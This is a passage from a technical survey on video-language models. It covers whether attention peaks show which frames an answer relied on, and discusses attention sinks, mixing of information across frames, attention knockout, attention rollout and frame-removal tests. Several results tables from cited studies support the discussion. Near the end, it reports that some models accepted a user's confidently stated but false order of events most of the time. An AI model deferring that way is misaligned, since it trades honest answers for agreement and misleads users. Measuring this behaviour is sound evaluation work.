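Position bias could explain much of the NExT-GQA result. If FrozenBiLM's averaged attention peaked at the same point in every video, the peak would fall inside the labelled segments about as often as a random instant would, because the segments are spread fairly evenly over the videos. It would also fall inside them about equally often for correct and incorrect answers. Xiao and colleagues' figures are close to that pattern, but their tables don't show where in the videos the peaks fell. FrozenBiLM's language model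 also lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so its biases may differ from those of newer models. And a fixed peak wouldn't easily explain why attention was better placed when the model correctly answered questions that needed the labelled frames, unless differences in segment length caused that.

Researchers could check this by plotting where the peaks fall or repeating the analysis with black frames. If the peaks stayed in place, most of the misplaced attention would be irrelevant to whether the answers were grounded.

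### Blocking the most attended frame

The black-frame test explains where the attention goes, but not whether the frame affects the answer. To find out, Liu and colleagues let LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B encode all the frames normally, then blocked attention to one frame's tokens in layers 1 to 31 of the language model. They tested the model on VideoHallucer, a benchmark that measures whether models accept false statements about a video.

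| Blocked frame | Accuracy (per cent) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.12 | – |
| Anchor frame | 29.29 | +2.17 |
| Random frame | 26.61 | −0.51 |
| Frame 4, not the anchor | 25.30 | −1.82 |

Blocking the anchor frame was the only one of the three changes that raised accuracy. If the model had needed that frame more than the others, blocking it should have lowered accuracy the most, so the most attended frame wasn't the most useful one on this benchmark.

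The differences are small, however. VideoHallucer groups its questions in pairs, and a model has to answer both correctly to get credit. The published scores are consistent with five categories of about 200 pairs each, so the gain from blocking the anchor frame is about 21 pairs out of almost 1,000. Whether that could be chance depends on how many pairs changed in either direction. If 60 pairs improved and 39 got worse, the net gain would be about two standard errors, but if 200 improved and 179 got worse, it would be about one.

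The questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent of the pairs right. All four scores in the table are within five points of that. A model this close to chance may not be using any of the frames well, and a small shift in its tendency to answer "yes" could change its score. The test therefore shows little about the case that matters most here, in which a model answers correctly while its attention peaks on an irrelevant frame. Liu and colleagues also ran the test on only one model, and frame 4 was the only other frame they blocked by itself.

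### Unused frames and harmful frames

The increase in accuracy when the anchor frame is blocked suggests that the frame does affect the answers, but makes them worse. If the model had not used the frame, one might expect blocking it to leave accuracy unchanged. Liu and colleagues believe that the anchor frame takes up so much attention that other frames contribute too little.

The masking test can't distinguish these readings because blocking a frame both removes its content and raises all the remaining attention weights. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the anchor frame, 0.10 on the other frames together and 0.60 on the text. After blocking, the other frames get 0.14 and the text gets 0.86. Accuracy could rise because the anchor frame had been misleading the model, or because the other frames or the text now have more influence.

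To separate these effects, researchers could keep all the attention weights from the original run and replace only the anchor frame's value vectors, for example with vectors from an unrelated video. How much the answer probabilities changed would show whether the model was using the frame's content. Researchers could then remove the frame's contribution without raising the other weights. If accuracy still rose, the frame's content had been lowering it, but if the gain disappeared, it had come from raising the other weights.

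Accuracy in the black-frame runs would also help, because those runs remove the frame's content while its position keeps attracting attention. Liu and colleagues used them only to track where attention went.

They did test a method, Decoder-side Temporal Rebalancing, that spreads attention more evenly over the frames. It raises the scores of all the visual tokens and gives an extra boost to the frames with less attention. The table shows the results for Video-LLaVA on two VideoHallucer categories, in per cent.

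| Version | Anchor frame's share of attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.6 | 21.26 |
| All visual tokens raised | 55.8 | 37.59 |
| Neglected frames raised | 49.0 | 28.59 |
| Both | 19.5 | 43.22 |

Less attention on the anchor frame didn't always mean higher accuracy. Raising attention to only the neglected frames reduced the anchor's share more than raising attention to all visual tokens, but accuracy was nine points lower than with the latter method. Raising attention to all visual tokens also increases the video's influence relative to the text, and some of the improvement may come from that rather than from a better balance between frames.

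On MVBench, a general test of video understanding, the full method raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points in the seven models tested. MVBench's questions are more like NExT-GQA's than VideoHallucer's are. The small gains suggest that how attention is distributed over frames often matters little for such questions, at least in the middle and late layers, where the method operates. This fits Gou and colleagues' finding that attention to the video in the later layers matters little for accuracy.

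Zhang and colleagues tried a similar redistribution in image models. Forcing the sinks' attention onto the image multiplied the attention on the relevant object by up to 2.6 but left accuracy unchanged.

The position of evidence in a video does affect some models' answers, however. *Video-LevelGauge* (2025) tested models on the same kind of short clip at different positions in a longer video, and found that the effect of position was similar whether the clip supplied two, six or eight frames. Attention biases could be making evidence at some positions harder to use, but the benchmark measures answers rather than attention, so it can't identify the cause.

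### Sinks that carry useful information

Some sinks do affect answers. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of sink in image models, one from the language model and one from the vision encoder (*To Sink or Not to Sink*). Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder typically gives three to five patches per picture unusually long vectors. The language model gives these patches about seven times as much attention as other patches. Their extreme values are in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, but Kang and colleagues check different dimensions, so the earlier masking experiment may have left many of these patches unblocked.

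Luo and colleagues used the language model to convert patches into words. In 300 pictures of cats, the encoder's sinks were strongly associated with "cat", while ordinary patches produced far fewer related words. The sinks seem to summarize large parts of the picture. The researchers then tested the model on 600 questions, giving it either only the sinks or only the other patches. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions about simple pictures as a whole. On questions about details in complex pictures, removing the sinks improved its results.

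Whether an analyst can safely ignore attention to a sink therefore depends partly on the question. In the kitchen clip, a sink patch at second 5 could be enough to answer "Where is the woman?", even if annotators marked a later segment, but it would be much less useful for identifying what she picks up at second 25.

The evidence from video is more limited. Kim and colleagues discarded about 90 per cent of LLaVA-OneVision's visual tokens, then had the model describe events and answer questions about them. Performance stayed about the same when they also removed 50 or 75 per cent of the remaining tokens they had identified as sinks. Replacing the sinks with the next most attended tokens reduced the number of false statements. In this test, at least, the sinks contributed little that the model couldn't get elsewhere. Kim and colleagues identified sinks by how often the same patch positions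 survived the pruning, not by the length of their vectors, so they may not have removed the same kind of token Luo and colleagues studied.

The three Gemma-4 models that Zhang and colleagues tested are a clearer exception. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text's sink, and a few image patches act as sinks instead. Unlike the sinks in the other models, these patches have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in their layers. Editing their keys changed 4 to 22 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. When the researchers shrank the picture so that the whole prompt fit within that limit, a third to a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text.

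*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that similar-looking sinks can come from different computations. Some let a head add almost nothing to the output, while others hold information that many tokens share. An attention map alone doesn't show which kind it contains. *RainFusion2.0* (2025) found that in models that generate video, the first frame attracts attention much as a sink does, but leaving it out of the attention calculation noticeably lowered video quality.

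## Whether a frame's tokens still hold only that frame's content

A frame's tokens may carry information about other frames. Some models combine neighbouring frames before the language model receives them, and inside the language model the tokens of later frames attend to those of earlier ones. When a model gives frame 20 a high attention weight, an analyst will normally conclude that the model used what frame 20 shows, but the tokens there may carry information about something that happened at frame 5.

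### A three-frame example

Suppose a clip has three frames, each represented by one token. A woman puts milk in the fridge in frame 1, closes the door in frame 2 and holds a cup in frame 3. The question is what she put away, so the labelled segment is frame 1. The model has two layers and one token for the question, and the weights below are invented.

| Layer | Position that attends | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Question |
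|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | Frame 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | Question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Question | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In layer 1, frame 3's token collects information about the milk from frame 1. In layer 2, the question's token collects that information from frame 3's token, and the model answers "milk". The layer-2 weights peak at frame 3, outside the labelled segment, although the answer relied on frame 1. Even blanking frame 3 might not change the answer, because its token could still relay the information from frame 1.

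In most video-language models, a frame's tokens can take in content from earlier frames but not later ones, because the mask stops them from attending to later frames. An attention peak outside the labelled segment can therefore reflect information from the segment only if it comes after it. Xiao and colleagues' tables don't separate peaks before the segment from peaks after it. Separating them wouldn't help for FrozenBiLM, because its tokens can attend in both directions.

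### Mixing before the language model

The vision encoder can mix content from different frames. Qwen2.5-VL merges frames in pairs, so the eight frames per video used in *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) became four. *POINTS-Long* (2026) describes an encoder whose last five layers let the compressed tokens of neighbouring frames exchange information.

The Q-Former in Video-LLaMA has a fixed set of learned query vectors, each of which can collect information from all the frames. *Aggregating Visual Information with Optimal Transport for VideoLM Token Compression* (2026) points out that the outputs of such a network need not correspond to particular input tokens. A high attention weight on one of these outputs therefore doesn't identify any frame. This is why Xiao and colleagues had to change Video-LLaMA's design before analysing it.

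Other encoders hardly mix frames. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) inspected the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. The encoder's first step roughly averages the two frames in each pair, and none of its 32 attention layers lets one pair attend to another. Each token therefore reaches the language model with content from only its own pair of frames, and any mixing across pairs has to happen after that.

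### Blocking attention between frames

Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, used attention knockout to find out where that happens. Their main model was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model they trained further on videos. It received eight frames per video and answered multiple-choice questions from TVBench, a benchmark designed to require understanding change over time. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly.

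Blocking frames from attending to earlier frames in the first 16 of the model's 32 layers made it lose between 18.0 and 60.8 per cent of these correct answers, depending on the task. In one example, the model had correctly answered that a purple sphere moved to the right, but with the block it answered that the sphere moved to the left. When the block was applied to the last 16 layers instead, the model lost only 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. The same kind of block had little effect on most tasks in the original image model, so the exchange between frames seems to develop during training on video.

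The researchers also blocked attention from the question to the video, and from the last token of the prompt to the question. They did this in four models and identified the layers where each link mattered.

| Model | Layers in total | Frame to frame | Video to question | Question to last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, trained on video | 32 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–25 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, trained on video | 40 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–30 |
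| Mini-InternVL-4B, trained on video | 32 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 11–30 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 28 | 1–15 | 6–20 | 21–28 |

These ranges are approximate because they come from a single task, each test blocked about nine layers at once, and the researchers counted a group of layers only if blocking around it lowered the answer's probability by more than 5 per cent. In the first model, blocking around layers 1 to 5 lowered it by 4.2 per cent, so some exchange probably begins before layer 6. Blocking one layer at a time had little effect, because the information could still get through in other layers.

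The overlap between the frame-to-frame and video-to-question columns is a problem for attention analysis, because the frames are still exchanging information, or have already done so, when information passes from the video to the question. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, blocking the exchange between frames did the most damage around layers 1 to 10, and blocking the transfer to the question did the most around layers 11 to 20. An attention curve from those later layers shows which positions the question tokens attended to after most of the mixing had taken place.

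Kim and colleagues tested whether the links they had identified were enough by switching off the others. This removed 58 per cent of the attention links in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but its accuracy on TVBench fell only from 51.5 to 51.2 per cent. Removing the same number of links at random lowered it to 40.1 per cent. VideoLLaMA3-7B scored two points higher with 42 per cent of its links removed.

The links the researchers removed included all direct attention from the last prompt token to the video. An attention curve from that token would therefore measure a connection that these models don't need, at least on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers left out the answer options and had the model complete a sentence, the last token did take information directly from the video.

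### Answers from the last frame

Shi and colleagues ran an experiment much like the three-frame example. They let the question's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend to only one of the four merged frames, in five layers at a time. On multiple-choice questions about time and change, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than eight percentage points when the question could attend only to the first frame. It usually fell by less than two points when the question could attend only to the last frame. They conclude that information about earlier events accumulates in the last frame.

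The last frame may also be the most informative, because it often shows the outcome of an action. To rule this out, the researchers reversed the videos for yes-or-no questions whose correct answer changes with the direction of time. The pattern also reversed, with the last frame now producing the largest drop and the first frame raising the probability. This supports their conclusion if they were still measuring the probability of the original answer, which the reversed order of events would make less likely. If they were measuring the new correct answer, however, the same picture was the most useful whether it came first or last, which would suggest that its own content mattered.

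Frames also exchange information with frames beyond their immediate neighbours. Letting each frame attend to the matching region of every earlier frame lowered the probability by less than one point, while letting it attend only to the previous frame, in full, lowered it more. Smoothing an attention curve over a few seconds would therefore not undo the mixing.

In another test, they let the question attend to no frame except the last in layers 10 to 20. On NExT-QA, the source of the NExT-GQA questions, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 71.9 per cent. A model can evidently answer most of these questions even when its middle layers draw only on a frame that may lie well outside the labelled segment. But the small loss doesn't show that the last frame carried the evidence from earlier ones, because many NExT-QA questions need no particular frame and the question could still attend to every frame in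 the first nine layers.

### How much of the mixing an answer needs

Gou and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how much exchange between frames matters. They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each, including LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision, on 32 frames per video. They separately blocked attention between frames (temporal), within a frame (spatial) and from the text to the video (language-to-video).

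Blocking temporal or spatial attention in every layer caused little loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks. Blocking language-to-video attention in every layer left the models with at most 70 per cent of their original accuracy, and in one case 48 per cent. When the researchers blocked four layers at a time, language-to-video attention was again usually the most important kind, and layers 12 to 16 stood out.

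To save computation, they also combined blocking temporal attention in layers 1 to 8 with removing the video's tokens after layer 18. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Version | Video-MME | MVBench | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | Original | 62.4 | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| | Video tokens removed after layer 18 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| | Both changes | 60.0 | 60.8 | 58.2 |
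| LLaVA-OneVision | Original | 59.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| | Video tokens removed after layer 18 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 64.4 |
| | Both changes | 58.0 | 57.6 | 65.2 |

Adding the temporal block lowered accuracy by two points in one case and very little in the others, while Kim and colleagues found losses of at least 18 per cent. The difference probably comes mainly from the questions. TVBench asks about things like the order of two actions or the direction of a movement, which a model often can't determine from separate frames. On Video-MME, Kim and colleagues found a clear effect for recognizing actions but a much smaller one for spatial questions. They also measured losses only among correct answers, whereas newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones in overall accuracy.

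The Keye-Video Team (*Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion*, 2026) found a similar split when it blocked attention between frames in five newer models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL families. Blocking the first half of the layers changed between 19 and 32 per cent of the answers, and extending the block to all layers shifted that share by at most 3.1 percentage points. In the most accurate model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, accuracy fell from 20.0 to 5.0 per cent on temporal questions but only from 27.5 to 20.0 per cent on perception questions. Each group had just 40 questions, so the temporal drop was from eight correct answers to two. The researchers had chosen unusually hard questions, and most answers were wrong even without a block.

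Gou and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy when they blocked exchange between frames, which shows that the models can answer without it. In the three-frame example, the question tokens could have received "milk" directly from frame 1 if frame 3 had not carried it. The models may still have drawn on mixed tokens in their ordinary runs, when the exchange was not blocked.

### How much a frame's tokens change

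The Keye-Video Team also measured mixing without blocking anything. They played each video forwards and backwards and compared each frame's average vector between the two runs, using one minus the cosine similarity. The result is zero if the surrounding frames and the frame's position make no difference. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this difference rose from 0.0001 at layer 1 to a peak of 0.079 at layer 17 of 36.

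Even when the difference between the two runs was largest, a frame's average vector had a similarity of about 0.92 between them. This might mean the tokens still mostly describe their own frame. But vectors inside a language model can be very similar even when they represent different things, and the Keye-Video Team don't report how similar the average vectors of two different frames would be. Averaging over a whole frame could also hide large changes in a few tokens.

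Other evidence suggests that later frames' tokens contain only some kinds of information about earlier frames. Sethuraman and colleagues cut pictures into four parts and asked questions that required combining them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 48 per cent correctly when the parts were arranged in a single image, but 4 per cent when each part was in a separate frame. People scored 96 and 84 per cent respectively. A late frame's tokens may therefore contain the fact that something moved to the right, but not enough visual detail to reconstruct the earlier picture.

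Kim and colleagues translated the vectors of video tokens into words at each layer, using the part of the model that normally produces its output. Words for objects and places appeared in earlier layers, on the tokens for the parts of the picture that showed them, while words for actions and changes appeared in later layers, mainly on the remaining tokens. In these examples, the tokens gained information about the sequence of events without losing the description of their own frame.

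Mixing information between frames can even help the model attend to the right frame. In an example with moving shapes, the word "begins" attended to the start of the video and "ends" to the end. When the researchers blocked this mixing, both words attended to whatever was closest to the question. The model may need to combine information from neighbouring frames before it can match frames to words about time.

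### Information that fades or moves

A model may also encode information about time and then lose it before answering. Sethuraman and colleagues tried to distinguish this from never encoding the information. At six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a fact from a network's internal vectors.

The probes identified camera movement correctly 39.3 per cent of the time at the vision encoder and 32 to 37 per cent of the time at later stages, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that the model never properly encoded the movement. The results were quite different for the direction of time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

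| Stage | Accuracy of the probe (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 |
| Projector, between encoder and language model | 71.3 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2 |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4 |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0 |

Sethuraman and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model encodes the signal and later overrides it. However, the probe received the whole sequence of frames in the first two stages and could compare them itself, whereas in the language model it received only the last visual token. The probe's success at layer 3 suggests that this token already contained information from earlier frames, although the last frame alone may sometimes reveal whether a video is running backwards.

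The fall by layer 18 doesn't show that the model lost the information either, because the question's tokens may have collected it by then. In the same model, Shi and colleagues found that the transfer of information from the frames' tokens to the question's tokens mattered most around layer 15. When they removed all the frames' tokens in layers 20 to 28, accuracy on NExT-QA stayed at 75.1 per cent.

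Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, examined the last token of the prompt, a better place to look for a loss. In three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they measured how much reversing the video changed that token's vector. For questions about time, but not for others, the difference peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then shrank. Adding it back in later layers improved the models' answers to these questions, so some of the information about frame order seems to fade after it reaches the text. *From Vision to Language* (2026) found a related pattern on temporal questions, where two models' preference for the correct caption declined in the later layers.

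Another of Sethuraman and colleagues' claims depends mainly on attention weights. When a prompt contained a confident false statement about the video, instruction-tuned models gave the video less attention, especially in the last layers, where its share fell by about 0.15. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that only an intervention such as attention knockout could show a causal effect. Blocking or removing the video in late layers usually has little effect on answers, so a drop in attention at layer 27 may be a symptom of the model's agreement with the false statement rather than its cause.

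### Tracing the mixing with attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to account for mixing using the attention weights themselves. Their method, attention rollout, follows every path from a position in the final layer back to the input. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths that end at the same token:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

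Here $A^{(\ell)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $L$ is the number of layers. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, and the method assumes that a token's old vector and the new information each contribute half.

In the three-frame example, four paths lead from the question back to frame 1. One is direct, and the others go through frame 2, frame 3 and the question's own earlier vector:

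$$0.025 \times 1 + 0.025 \times 0.25 + 0.30 \times 0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.05 = 0.17$$

The same calculation gives 0.07 for frame 2 and 0.21 for frame 3. Rollout raises frame 1 from a twelfth of frame 3's weight to about four fifths, but frame 3 still ranks first. If the old vector contributed 30 per cent instead of half, frame 1 would rank first, with 0.29 to frame 3's 0.22. Which frame seems to matter most can therefore depend on an assumption that nobody has checked for the model in question.

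Rollout still averages over heads and ignores the value vectors. It also leaves out the normalization and feed-forward steps, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) explains, so it doesn't follow the actual changes in a token's vector.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each word's score with the effect of replacing the word. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

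Neither model had a mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones, and the researchers warn that such a mask biases rollout towards early tokens. If three single-token frames each spread their attention evenly over themselves and any earlier frames, then after 36 layers, rollout from frame 3 assigns more than 99.9 per cent to frame 1, whatever the frames show. The researchers recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Without this correction, a rollout curve for a video-language model could peak at the start of almost every video.

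### Layers at which a frame-level reading is defensible

In the first few layers, attention to a frame is most clearly attention to that frame's own content, provided the encoder has not already mixed the frames. The Keye-Video Team cut each frame off from the other frames and from the text in the first 6 of Gemma 4 12B's 48 layers, and 91.2 per cent of the answers stayed the same. But cutting only the links between text and video in those layers left 95.0 per cent unchanged, so those links hardly affect the answers. Separating frames early has larger effects in some other models. Blocking exchange between frames around layers 1 to 5 of VideoLLaMA3-7B lowered the answer's probability by 65 per cent, and isolating the frames in the first 4 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B changed 40 per cent of its answers, for reasons the team could not determine.

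In roughly the last third of the layers, frame-level attention does little to explain a multiple-choice answer, because the video information needed for the answer has usually moved into the text tokens by then.

The middle layers are the most informative and the hardest to interpret. In models that attend only backwards, an attention peak on a frame in these layers supports the conclusion that the text drew on information from that frame or an earlier one. Attributing the information to that frame alone is more reasonable for questions about appearance than for questions about the order of events. The heads that Du and colleagues selected in Qwen3-VL-8B are mostly in or near these layers, and their attention still tended to fall within the described event, so the location of attention is still somewhat informative even when content has mixed across frames.

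For a particular answer, an analyst can test whether the attention peak depends on information carried over from other frames. The test blocks attention between frames in all the layers before the one under study, along with any route through timestamps or other text between the frames. If the answer and the peak both stay the same, the peak doesn't depend on that information. If either changes, the test is inconclusive, because the block may also have disrupted how the model matches words to frames.

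## Whether the answer depends on the frames people mark as relevant

Researchers can test more directly whether an answer relied on a frame by changing the frame and asking the question again. In a frame-removal test, they blank, replace or leave out chosen frames before the model processes the video. The original content of those frames then can't reach the answer, even through other frames' tokens, so the test avoids the mixing problem that complicates attention maps.

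On NExT-GQA, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when models received only frames from outside the labelled segment, so the labelled frames seemed almost unnecessary. Tests of newer models on other questions have found average losses of about 15 points, and much of the difference seems to come from the questions.

### Greying equal numbers of frames

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, wrote questions that are hard to answer by guessing. A typical one is "Which object in this video am I thinking of?", followed by clues such as "It collides with something blue." Each question has two to seven clues, which together fit only one candidate in the video. Other tasks involve identifying when an event happened or when an action starts and ends. The videos show computer-generated collisions (CLEVRER), everyday activities at home (Charades) and short filmed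 scenes (Perception Test).

The models received 24 frames, each with a written time. Evidence frames are those that the datasets' annotations show contain the events in the clues. The researchers ran 3,214 questions with the frames intact, with evidence frames replaced by plain grey images, and with the same number of randomly chosen other frames replaced. If 16 of the 24 frames were evidence, they replaced only 8 of them, because there were only 8 other frames for the comparison.

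The equal count matters because grey frames could harm a model simply by being strange or by leaving it less video. Greying other frames has the same side effects, so it works as a placebo. The measure is the difference in accuracy between the two damaged versions:

$$R = \text{Acc}(\text{other frames grey}) - \text{Acc}(\text{evidence frames grey})$$

When the whole question was given at once, $R$ averaged 15.0 percentage points across seven models and five tasks. The published accuracies average about 48 per cent with intact frames, 49 per cent with the other frames greyed and 34 per cent with the evidence frames greyed. So greying frames substantially lowered accuracy only when those frames contained the evidence.

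The table gives $R$ for each model. In the last two columns, the researchers spread the clues over several turns of a conversation and either kept or removed the model's earlier replies before its final answer.

| Model | Whole question at once | Several turns, replies kept | Several turns, replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.3 | 4.0 | 21.9 |
| o3 | 19.2 | 15.7 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
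| InternVL3.5-14B | 16.7 | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.5 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 8.2 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 7.6 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Average | 15.0 | 5.7 | 13.7 |

Some of the low values come from models that couldn't do the task. When LLaVA-Video-7B was given the whole question at once and asked for the start and end of an action in Charades, its gap was only 0.5 points, but it got 1 per cent of those questions right with intact frames, so it had almost no correct answers to lose. On CLEVRER questions about the time of an event, its gap was 0.2 points and it scored 22 per cent with intact frames. Those videos last about five seconds, and an answer within half a second counts as correct, so random guessing would score about 20 per cent.

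### Evidence that has already passed into text

The middle column seems to show that models in a conversation largely stop relying on the video. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model's own earlier replies make its final answer less sensitive to the supporting frames. But the researchers greyed the frames only for the final answer, so the model wrote its earlier replies while it could see the intact video. If it had already written "the red cylinder" after seeing the collision, its final answer could depend on the collision through those words.

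With all 24 frames grey, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 5.6 per cent of the questions correctly when it received the whole question at once. When the conversation included its earlier replies, it answered 37.8 per cent correctly, three percentage points less than with intact frames. A frame-removal test therefore has to change the frames before the model writes anything about them, including any reasoning before the answer.

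### Replacing the frames that show two events

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, avoided annotation by placing the evidence in the videos. They inserted two short clips of different actions into an unrelated background video and asked models which action came first. Each video had a second version with the clips swapped. The models received 16 frames, including one of each action.

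The score is $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the share of correct answers, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.65, or 73 to 83 per cent correct. When the researchers replaced the two action frames with background, all five dropped to 0.00. In the placebo test, which removed the same number of background frames, the five models scored between 0.49 and 0.65.

The exact zero was inevitable because a video and its twin are identical without the action frames, so any answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other. The placebo result is more informative because it shows that the models didn't need those background frames.

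The other four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, scored between 0.00 and 0.04 even with both actions visible, so removing frames can't show what they rely on.

How much the five models relied on the action frames also depended on the prompt. When the user firmly stated an order of events, four of the models accepted it 82 to 95 per cent of the time if it was false and 95 to 99 per cent of the time if it was true. Whether the stated order matched the video changed how often each of these models agreed by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The fifth model, InternVL3-8B, accepted 26 per cent of false orders and 77 per cent of true ones.

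### Why the NExT-GQA models lost so little

A model can't use general knowledge to work out which of two unrelated clips came first, and can rarely use it to identify the one object that fits seven clues. General knowledge is more useful on NExT-QA, the source of the NExT-GQA questions. According to Loginova and colleagues, the wrong options in NExT-QA came from 50 candidates, with near-duplicates of the correct answer filtered out, so people can sometimes answer sensibly without watching the video. Text-only FrozenBiLM got more than half of the NExT-GQA questions right. The five open models in Suresh and colleagues' experiment averaged about 10 per cent when every frame was grey, partly because they had no list of options to choose from.

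Even when a NExT-QA question needs the video, almost any frame may be enough to answer it. Xiao and colleagues report 49.3 per cent accuracy for a text-only model, 60.6 per cent for a single-frame model and 63.2 per cent for the best video model. The single-frame model thus achieved about four fifths of the best video model's gain over the text-only model. Labelled segments cover only about a sixth of an average NExT-GQA video, so most frames lie outside them.

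The models may also account for some of the difference, because newer ones can distinguish frames in more detail. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions, each with the objects that serve as evidence marked. They pixelated either those objects or other regions chosen at random. All figures are percentages.

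| Model | Intact video | Evidence pixelated | Other regions pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.3 | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

Pixelating the evidence lowered the score by about 20 points, and pixelating other regions lowered it by 5 or 6. But the marked objects are often central to the action, and hiding them may disrupt a model more than hiding part of a wall. Wang and colleagues also left out ambiguous questions and questions whose evidence spans the whole video, so their test doesn't separate the effect of newer models from that of better questions. Repeating NExT-GQA's comparison of frames inside and outside the marked segments with a newer model would separate the two.

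### Varying the number of key and irrelevant frames

In long videos, the evidence can be a tiny part of the input. In *Attend and Replay*, Hou, Zhang and Huang (2025) collected about 600 questions about actions in videos longer than five minutes. For more than half of the questions, the key frames made up less than 5 per cent of the video.

The researchers gradually removed key frames from the input of Qwen2.5-VL-7B while keeping the others. Accuracy fell as they removed more, reaching about 25 per cent when none were left, regardless of how long the evidence had been. They attribute the remaining correct answers to guessing. Accuracy also fell steadily when they kept all the key frames and gradually added irrelevant ones, so having the evidence in the input was evidently not enough for the model to use it.

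The way they chose the questions makes both results more likely. To find the key frames, they had split each video into segments, asked a model the question about each segment separately, and kept only questions it answered correctly from exactly one segment. This excludes questions with evidence in several places. The model had also answered wrongly from every other segment, so adding frames from those segments could be expected to cause errors. The experiment shows what happens when the evidence is in one place, but not how common such questions are.

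Hou and colleagues also found that attention, averaged over heads, was more concentrated on the key frames when the model answered correctly. The same was true of the NExT-GQA questions that needed the labelled frames.

### Necessary frames and sufficient frames

Frames are necessary for an answer if the model fails to give it without them, and sufficient if the model gives it with only those frames. The same information can appear in many frames of a video, so each of them may be sufficient on its own and none necessary.

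Suppose that only two of the frames the model receives from the kitchen clip show the woman holding the cup, one at second 25, inside the labelled segment, and one at second 34, after it. The model might give "a cup" these probabilities:

| Frames available | Probability of "a cup" |
|---|---|
| All frames | 0.90 |
| All except second 25 | 0.88 |
| All except second 34 | 0.88 |
| All except both | 0.30 |

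Removing either frame alone causes a drop of 0.02, while removing both causes a drop of 0.60. An analyst who removed each frame separately would conclude that neither mattered. If the analyst removed one and then the other without restoring the first, the first removal would seem to cause a drop of 0.02 and the second a drop of 0.58, regardless of the order.

The labelled segment in this example contains only one of the two useful frames, so a test like the one on NExT-GQA would show that the model barely needs that segment. If the model's attention also peaked at second 34, both methods would suggest that the answer isn't grounded, even though the model saw the cup in the woman's hand. The probabilities show only that the model needed at least one of the two frames, not whether it originally used second 25, second 34 or both.

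Two recent experiments suggest that this kind of redundancy is common. *Frame Differential On-Policy Self-Distillation for Video Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 questions. Accuracy was 48.6 per cent with up to 16 frames spread over the video, and 44.2 and 44.8 per cent with two random selections of four frames. In *RSVideo* (2026), a benchmark of remote-sensing videos, a fine-tuned model scored 23.5 per cent from text alone, 33.2 per cent with one random frame and 36.6 per cent with the full video. The gap between one frame and the full video was much larger on some types of question, up to 8.7 points.

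*VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can often recover evidence from neighbouring frames when a few frames are missing. Its method for reducing false statements therefore hides the most attended patches in every frame. A frame-removal test can similarly deal with redundancy by jointly removing all the frames that show the same thing.

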